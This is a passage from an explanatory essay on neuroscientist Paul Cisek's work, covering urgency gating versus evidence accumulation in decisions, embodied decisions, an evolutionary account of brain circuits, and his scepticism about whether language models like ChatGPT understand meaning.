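The dispute is mainly about whether people discard old evidence so quickly. Matthew Carland, Encarni Marcos, Thura and Cisek (2016) tested this with moving dots. The motion was weak, and on some trials they added a brief pulse of extra motion 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds after the start. To slow people down without telling them to, they mixed in other trials in which the motion could become stronger if the viewer waited, and 42 of the 44 participants did slow down.

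An accumulator should still be influenced by an early pulse when it takes longer to decide. But among the quicker participants, the 100-millisecond pulse had an effect when they were deciding fast and no significant effect when they slowed down. The reverse was true of the 400-millisecond pulse. Cisek argues that no setting of the drift-diffusion model can reproduce this pattern. From one participant's data, the researchers estimated that evidence leaks away with a time constant of 100 to 250 milliseconds. The slower participants showed no effect of any pulse in either condition. A fast leak would explain this, but so would a pulse that was too weak.

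Jasper Winkel and colleagues (2014) had found the opposite, that motion at the start of a trial does influence the later decision. Carland, Thura and Cisek replied in 2015 that the decisions had been too quick for the effect of the early evidence to fade. The arithmetic supports them, since with a time constant of 167 milliseconds, which Cisek used in one of his fits, 30% of a pulse's effect remains after 200 milliseconds, 9% after 400, and less than 1% after a second. So the result neither ruled out nor supported urgency gating.

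Guy Hawkins and colleagues (2015) raised a broader objection. They compared constant and falling thresholds across several data sets from people and monkeys, and the constant threshold did better overall. They added that the answer may depend on the task and on how much the subjects have practised, and laboratory monkeys practise a great deal. Cisek replies that the evidence in these tasks was constant. If urgency gating can explain decisions with both constant and changing evidence, he thinks it would be odd to use a separate model for each, because the brain would also need a way to switch between them.

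The next experiment did use changing evidence, so that reply doesn't apply to it. Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, showed moving dots to 70 people. A brief early pulse agreed or conflicted with the later motion, which strengthened at different rates, so some decisions took much longer than others. The pulse affected accuracy and response time by about the same amount whatever the rate. On the usual reasoning, this counts against a leak, because a leak should weaken the pulse's effect as decisions get slower.

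Evans and colleagues then simulated both models and found that the usual reasoning was wrong, because the urgency-gating model also predicted a steady effect across the different rates. It failed instead because it predicted almost no effect on response time and too small an effect on accuracy. The drift-diffusion model did better overall, although it exaggerated the effect on response time. On both sides, much of the earlier argument had relied on what researchers expected the models to predict rather than on simulations.

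Later results have been mixed. Ferrucci, Genovesio and Marcos (2021), in *The importance of urgency in decision making based on dynamic information*, found that a model with a filter and urgency fitted better than accumulation even when the evidence disappeared from view in stages. Marcos had worked on the Montreal pulse experiment, so the confirmation is not entirely independent. *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* reports that people watching a pigeon drift left or right usually chose when the distance it had moved reached a limit. As in the tokens task, the accumulated evidence was on the screen, so the experiment could not show how long people remember it.

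The most useful development may be a model that contains both theories. Vanderbilt psychologist Jennifer Trueblood described it in the university's *Vanderbilt and Australian researchers collaborate to solve decades-long debate about decision making* (2020) as a generalised version of urgency gating that can measure how strongly each process contributes. When her group fitted the model to human decisions, urgency and accumulation had roughly equal weight, and the leak had a time scale of 200 to 250 milliseconds. The leak is close to Cisek's estimate, but he did not propose equal weighting. For people watching moving dots, some mixture of the two now looks more likely than either original model.

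### Deciding while moving

Even in the tokens task, the subject sits still, decides and then moves. Cisek's more recent work concerns what he calls embodied decisions. *On the challenges and mechanisms of embodied decisions* (Cisek and Pastor-Bernier, 2014) defined these as decisions between actions during ongoing activity. Its example is a mouse running toward an obstacle. At first the mouse can keep going straight, because the routes to the left and right are still close enough to average. As it gets nearer, the middle route becomes useless and it has to pick a side, so its own running creates the choice and sets the deadline. *Embodied decisions as active inference* gives a similar example of a lion choosing which gazelle to chase.

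In such cases, the geometry of the scene and the mechanics of the body matter at least as much as the reward. Cos and Cisek studied the mechanics in experiments they published with Nicolas Bélanger in 2011. People choosing between two reaches tended to prefer the one that was mechanically easier for the arm, even when the two began in much the same way, so they must predict something about the effort of a movement before they choose it.

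Andrea Green, who studies how the brain tracks the body's motion through space, has worked with Cisek on whether this still holds once a person is moving. In a 2020 experiment with Julien Michalski, people followed a moving target with one hand and could switch to a new target when it appeared. They switched more often to near or large targets but, to the researchers' surprise, did not favour movements that took less energy. In 2024, César Canaveral, William Lata, Green and Cisek had people choose between continuing to follow a target along its path and following another that gradually veered away. This time people did take effort into account. The researchers concluded that people can compare the effort of two similar actions, such as two kinds of tracking, more easily than that of a tracking movement and a sudden reach.

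Cisek's work with Giovanni Pezzulo, a cognitive scientist in Rome, has been mainly theoretical. In *Navigating the Affordance Landscape* (2016), they proposed that actions compete at several levels at once, and that animals choose some actions for the new opportunities they will create. Climbing a hill, for example, may be worthwhile because of what the animal can reach from the top. Both men also contributed to *Beyond simple laboratory studies* (Maselli, Gordon and colleagues, 2023), which reviews ways to model less constrained behaviour.

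The laboratory's 2022 recruitment notice, *Postdoctoral and doctoral studies in the neuroscience of real-time, embodied decision-making*, announced projects with Green that would use virtual reality with both people and monkeys. It also listed magnetic recordings of human brain activity with Karim Jerbi, and models of neural circuits and artificial learning systems with Guillaume Lajoie and Irina Rish. A joint notice from 2026, the University of Montreal's *Doctoral and postdoctoral studies in the neuroscience of dynamic action planning*, adds machines that move the whole body. The group plans to use them to study how people and monkeys plan a reach while their whole body is being moved, which combines Green's subject with Cisek's.

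In a notice from early 2026, Cisek described experiments in which monkeys will forage in virtual reality and also move freely in a large enclosure, where cameras will track their movements. Many electrodes in the cortex and basal ganglia will record wirelessly. Researchers cannot calculate the evidence available to a freely moving monkey as exactly as Thura and Cisek could after each token. In *Toward a neuroscience of natural behavior*, Cisek and Green (2024) recommended making experiments more natural one step at a time so that the results remain interpretable. Virtual reality is a sensible intermediate step, since the experimenters still control what the animal sees.

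## Explaining the brain through its evolution, and what Cisek says about AI

Cisek worked out the theory behind his interest in natural behaviour long before he had his own laboratory. In 1999, a few years after finishing his doctorate, he published "Beyond the computer metaphor: Behaviour as interaction". In it, he argued that behaviour is a form of control, in which an animal acts to bring itself into a better state. He applied the same idea to communication and to how words and other symbols get their meaning.

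The 1999 paper also traced the information-processing view to a much older belief. Philosophers such as Plato and Descartes thought the mind was not physical, so they needed something to connect it to the world. Perception presented the world to the mind, and action carried out the mind's will. Scientists later replaced the non-physical mind with computation, but kept perception on one side of it and action on the other.

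This history is plausible, but an idea with a bad origin can still be right. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) gave a better reason to look for other concepts. Any two systems in the brain must have evolved from a single earlier system, so a theory that separates them should be able to explain how they diverged.

### Building a theory in the order of evolution

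In 2019, Cisek proposed a method called phylogenetic refinement, named after phylogeny, the evolutionary history of species. It starts with the simplest control loop our distant ancestors are likely to have had, then adds later mechanisms in the order they seem to have evolved. Each addition must modify something the animal already had.

Francis Crick had recommended the opposite order, finding out how a mechanism works before worrying about how it evolved. Cisek replies that evolution can only alter the way an existing animal develops, whereas an engineer starts with a problem and designs a solution. An alteration early in development tends to disrupt everything that comes after, so many good designs were never available, and the best solution to a problem may be a poor guide to what the brain does. Old solutions are also hard to discard. On Stimulating Brains, he gave the example of an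 animal surrounded by predators, whose descendants can't go a single generation without an escape circuit while evolution builds a better one.

Nobody can record brain activity from an extinct animal, so Cisek looks for living species that split from our lineage long ago and seem to have changed little since. The amphioxus and the lamprey are especially useful. The amphioxus is a small marine filter feeder with a light-sensitive patch that can't form an image. The lamprey, a jawless fish, has image-forming eyes, basal ganglia and a telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. These features probably evolved after our lineage split from that of the amphioxus but before it split from that of the lamprey. The octopus is much less useful because its lineage has changed so much since it split from ours.

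### Feeding and fleeing

Cisek's sequence begins before nerves evolved. A living cell keeps its internal chemistry within a safe range, and when food runs short, moving somewhere else can help it do so. On this view, behaviour is metabolism extended into the surroundings. Cisek calls a condition an "impetus" if it motivates an action that tends to remove it. Hunger, for example, makes an animal look for food, and eating ends the hunger.

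Cisek suggests that early animals, more than 750 million years ago, were shaped like upside-down cups and had two groups of nerve cells. Cells at the top sensed chemicals and light and released hormones. Cells around the opening at the bottom produced rhythmic contractions. When the animal was hungry, these contractions drew in water for it to filter for food if food was present, and otherwise moved the animal elsewhere. The top group later became the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, temperature and other bodily functions, and the bottom group became most of the rest of the nervous system.

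Jellyfish and anemones still show traces of the two groups. Cisek also points to dopamine, which makes animals as different as worms, molluscs and vertebrates search close to where they have just found food. Following Thomas Hills and his colleagues, he suggests that dopamine originally switched animals between nearby and distant searching, and that its role in learning from reward came later.

Cisek acknowledges that the feeding scenario is hypothetical. The dopamine evidence is also weaker than it looks. Mac Shine, a neuroscientist at the University of Sydney who appeared with him on Stimulating Brains, noted that dopamine has appeared, disappeared and reappeared several times in evolution. Distantly related species may therefore have evolved similar uses for it separately. Many animals alternate between short local searches and long journeys, but so do microorganisms, which have no neurons.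 This suggests that the strategy works well, but not necessarily that they all inherited it.

The next step is escape. By about 540 million years ago, our ancestors were worm-like swimmers that probably resembled the amphioxus. When a shadow falls on an amphioxus, its light-sensitive cells excite a group of neurons that make it swim away until the shadow has gone. Patterns of gene activity suggest that this circuit corresponds to the tectum, a part of the vertebrate midbrain that helps turn the eyes and body.

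### Turning toward food

The light-sensitive patch then split in two, and the halves moved to the sides of the head and eventually became eyes. Each eye came to connect mainly to the opposite side of the tectum, which connected to the swimming centre on its own side. A shadow on the left therefore made the animal turn right, away from the threat. To reach food, an animal must turn toward it, and early vertebrates evolved a second circuit for this, whose output crossed back to the other side.

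Researchers have found both circuits in the lamprey by stimulating its tectum with weak currents. Some sites produce escape movements, while a region near the front makes the animal turn toward something and swim to it. Rodents have the same two circuits. Stimulating the part of their tectum that receives signals from above produces defensive behaviour, and stimulating the part that receives signals from below produces approach. This makes sense because rodents' predators often come from above and their food is near the ground. This is the best-supported step in the sequence, because experimenters can see what the circuits do in living animals whose ancestors separated about 520 million years ago.

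The two circuits also need different ways of choosing. If one predator is 40 degrees to the left of straight ahead and another is 40 degrees to the right, the average of the two escape directions is straight back, which takes the animal away from both. If two pieces of food are in those positions, each 10 cm away, the average direction is straight ahead, and the animal passes about 6.4 cm from each and eats neither. To reach either piece, it has to suppress one response completely. The lamprey's tectum does this through inhibition between competing cells, much as in Cisek's 2006 model of competing reaches.

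### From smell to the cortex

While the tectum was improving, an area concerned with smell grew out of the hypothalamus and became the telencephalon, which let animals judge food before they ate it. The telencephalon's pallium produced various smell-guided actions, and the part beneath it, which became the basal ganglia, selected among them. One side of the pallium specialised in eating what was nearby, while the side that eventually became the hippocampus specialised in travelling to better places.

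Much of the evidence again comes from the lamprey. The circuits of its basal ganglia match a mammal's in every detail that researchers have studied. Like the mammalian cortex, its pallium contains a map of visual space and an area where stimulation produces movements. Cisek accepts that the two could have evolved separately, but thinks similarities in their connections and chemistry make a common origin more likely.

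In mammals, the region between the two sides of the pallium expanded enormously into the neocortex. Cisek says it is hard to know why. One possible reason is that fibres from the thalamus, which carries sensory signals to the cortex, enter this region at right angles to its surface in mammals and form columns that evolution can easily repeat. In birds and reptiles, the fibres run along the surface. Life on land probably mattered too. Cisek told Stimulating Brains that animals can see perhaps a thousand times further in air than in water, and that planning ahead isn't much use to an animal that can see only one body length in front of it.

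This brings the sequence to the affordance competition hypothesis, in which the upper part of the neocortex maps space and specifies possible actions, while the lower part identifies objects and their value and helps select among the actions. The 2019 paper adds a distinction between choosing a kind of action and choosing its target. If a fruit is out of reach, an animal has to walk before it can grasp, and Cisek suggests that the basal ganglia choose between walking and reaching. Once the animal has settled on reaching, the cortex chooses which fruit to reach for. This would help explain why the pallidal cells in the tokens task didn't follow the evidence for one target over the other, since both options were reaches. For the same reason, the task can't show whether the basal ganglia choose between walking and reaching.

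### Why there is no reptile underneath

In Cisek's sequence, early vertebrates already had nearly all the basic parts of a mammal's brain half a billion years ago, long before there were reptiles. This contradicts a popular account in which a rational mammalian cortex sits on top of a primitive brain inherited from reptiles. Modern reptiles are also our relatives, not our ancestors, and they have their own version of the region that became the neocortex.

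The popular account is also wrong about how the parts relate. Cisek described the cortex to Stimulating Brains as an elaborate front end to the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives most of their input. For much of vertebrate history, the midbrain steered the animal from moment to moment, and the forebrain adjusted that steering according to what was worth approaching and when. The mammalian cortex gained strong direct connections to the circuits that produce movement, but it still works through older loops.

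The sequence also supports Cisek and Kalaska's earlier suggestion that the brain has no single system for making decisions. The hypothalamus selects between feeding and resting, the tectum between approaching and fleeing, and the cortex among several possible movements. These circuits evolved at different times and may work in different ways, so Cisek thinks it is a mistake to search for one mechanism for all of them. The same reasoning would settle a long argument over whether the posterior parietal cortex represents what an animal attends to or what it intends to do, because researchers would not have to choose between the two if the area arbitrates between possible actions.

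He also uses evolution to test other people's theories. According to one influential theory, the motor system continuously works out the least costly of all the possible ways to complete a movement. Cisek doubts that an amphioxus could do this, and asks at what point its descendants would have acquired a representation of cost and reorganised their control around it. He knows of nobody who has proposed such a history, but he doesn't say that none is possible, so he is asking for more work rather than refuting the theory. A simple feedback loop can produce efficient movements without calculating their cost, so the theory might describe the result correctly even if it is wrong about the mechanism.

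### How much of the history is secure

In *Resynthesizing cognition*, a Psychonomic Society commentary on the 2019 paper, Antonia Hamilton praised the breadth of the paper's evidence. She wrote that others had made similar arguments about the mind and the body, but few had supported them with so much data. She wanted more detailed arguments about cognitive maps and mental representations, and asked whether the framework could explain social behaviour such as flocking, mating and parenting. She also suggested that the framework needed a catchier name.

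Anatomists disagree about parts of this evolutionary sequence. The idea that the telencephalon grew out of the hypothalamus comes from Luis Puelles, whose school disagrees with Larry Swanson's about how the forebrain is organised. Cisek sides with Puelles but admits that he speculates about function in ways Puelles might reject. Experts also disagree about the origin of the connections from the pallium down to the circuits that produce movement. Georg Striedter and Glenn Northcutt think that mammals and birds evolved them separately, while Sten Grillner's work on lampreys suggests that they are ancestral.

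One of these disputes affects Cisek's own work on decisions. In his account of urgency, signals from the basal ganglia return to the cortex and strengthen the winning action. They return through the thalamus, a route that the anatomist Ann Butler considered an innovation of mammals. Birds have a similar loop, but Cisek told Stimulating Brains that he didn't know whether the evidence supported one in other vertebrates. If Butler was right, this part of the urgency mechanism is much younger than the basal ganglia, whose earlier output went mostly to the midbrain.

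Using living animals as stand-ins for ancestors poses a more general problem. Fossils from about 350 million years ago look much like modern lampreys, but they don't preserve the brain's wiring. Cisek relies on agreement between several kinds of evidence, including fossils, genes, embryos and experiments on living species. This works well for the tectum but much less well for the first feeding loops.

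### Does it reach language and thought?

Cisek acknowledges that his sequence ends before the abilities that most interest psychologists, but he does offer a first step toward abstract thought. An early vertebrate that learned its way around to find food would at first have used that knowledge only when hungry. If the learning later continued when it wasn't hungry, the animal would have acquired a map of its surroundings that it could use for other purposes. This knowledge describes the world, but Cisek thinks it gets its meaning from having begun as part of a control loop.

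Cisek explains language in a similar way, borrowing from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. A baby that needs something makes a noise, and a parent works out what is wrong and fixes it. With the parent's help, the baby learns to make different noises for different needs. The noise can be short and symbolic because the parent does the rest, without the baby having to explain how to walk to the refrigerator or hold the bottle.

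This is a reasonable account of how requests begin, but it leaves much unexplained about grammar and about sentences on subjects nobody can act on, such as prime numbers. In the Brain Inspired episode *John Krakauer Returns… Again*, the neuroscientist John Krakauer said he was baffled by people who deny that higher cognition exists, and by those who "concoct a sensory motor origin" for it. He was speaking generally, but Cisek is trying to provide such an origin.

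Cisek leaves open the possibility that humans evolved a new, serial thinking system that runs on the older architecture like a program. He thinks such a large redesign is unlikely to have happened in the last few million years, after nearly a billion years of gradual change. However, human language is also unusual and appears to be recent, so the short time doesn't rule out a new system. Old circuits may have taken on a new use without much rewiring.

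### Alternatives to the computer metaphor

Cisek returned to the subject of his 1999 paper in a joint article, *In search for an alternative to the computer metaphor of the mind* (Kelty-Stephen, Cisek and colleagues, 2022). In it, eight groups of authors each explained what they understood by the computer metaphor, where it fails, what should replace it and what evidence supports the replacement.

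"The brain is a control system" is probably Cisek's contribution, judging by its subject and the order of the authors. Its glossary defines a control system as one that regulates its inputs by giving suitable output commands. A thermostat, for example, switches the heating on and off to control the temperature it measures. Similarly, an animal moves to keep its own condition, and what it senses, within acceptable limits. Others have reached this view separately. Henry Yin, a Duke University neuroscientist featured on *Brain Inspired*, also describes the brain as a hierarchy of control loops.

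The other groups proposed quite different replacements, including a fractal antenna, a resonating system and a structure that maintains itself through a flow of energy. In their introduction, Madhur Mangalam and Damian Kelty-Stephen suggested that some mental processes may not be computable. The idea of a control system does not require this, and Cisek has spent his career simulating such systems on ordinary computers.

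### What Cisek says about AI

Cisek discussed AI in some detail on Stimulating Brains. The episode is undated, but he and the host, Andreas Horn, talked about an early ChatGPT, and Horn referred to a sixth version as still to come. Horn suggested a parallel between brains and language models. In his comparison, animals evolved to do the simple task of controlling their surroundings, and engineers trained ChatGPT to do the simple task of predicting the next word, but doing either task well required something very complicated.

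Cisek disagreed, because ChatGPT was not trying to control anything. He said it had passively absorbed the patterns in human language without access to what the words mean, and he didn't believe it had anything like human intelligence. He compared it to a model that predicts the noise of an aeroplane. Such a model could be accurate in every detail, and one could probably use it to work out how high the plane was flying, but it would not be an aeroplane. For Cisek, meaning comes from being part of a loop that ultimately serves to keep an animal fed, safe and alive.

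He also mentioned the psychologist Alison Gopnik's comparison of such systems to a library. He had asked ChatGPT to stack blocks and found it impressive, but it made mistakes that he thought no human would ever make. He didn't rule out a machine that understands, but he thought the trouble was that "what we've asked it to do is very far from what we're doing".

Horn answered that predicting words as well as ChatGPT did must require some model of the world. He had seen it reason correctly about whether a wire threaded through a loop in different ways would end up attached to the loop, and he doubted that it had simply read the answer. He added that people make plenty of stupid mistakes too. The aeroplane comparison supports Horn's argument. A model of a plane's noise doesn't fly, but if one can recover the plane's altitude from it, the model has learned something about the plane as well as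 the sound.

Other researchers are sceptical of language models for different reasons. After Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues argued that the brain handles language and thought separately, the linguist Kyle Mahowald told The New York Times (2024) that this might explain why ChatGPT was so good at some tasks and so bad at others. On this view, a system could learn to write fluently without learning to reason. The philosopher Guy Dove thought Fedorenko's group had separated the two too sharply. If he is right, a system that learns from language may pick up more of human thinking than Mahowald's explanation suggests.

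The success of language models is awkward for anyone who thinks intelligence has to grow out of movement. Krakauer called it ironic that the excitement in AI is now about systems that depend entirely on a human product. Cisek could reply that the models rely on text written by people who had bodies and purposes. That would explain how the models acquired so much knowledge without acting in the world, but it would not show that they lack this knowledge.

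Cisek returned to AI in about the last 35 minutes of *750 Million Years of Brain Evolution in 2 Hours 3 Minutes*, an episode of Evan McGloughlin's podcast The Giant's Shoulder. Topics included how symbols get their meaning, the role of motion in artificial general intelligence, and whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about the future.

In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a model that controls a robot arm. Its engineers took models trained on text and images from the web and trained them further on recordings of robots carrying out tasks. RT-2 could then follow some instructions about objects that weren't in the robot recordings, so what it had learned from the web helped it to act. Because a model steering a robot works in a closed loop, this is some evidence against the idea that a system built on language can't learn to control a body, although RT-2 needed examples of movement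 as well as text.

RT-2 doesn't refute what Cisek said about meaning, because the robot has nothing like hunger and loses nothing if it fails. That part of his position is much harder to test, because he would need to name something a machine can't do unless its survival depends on the outcome.
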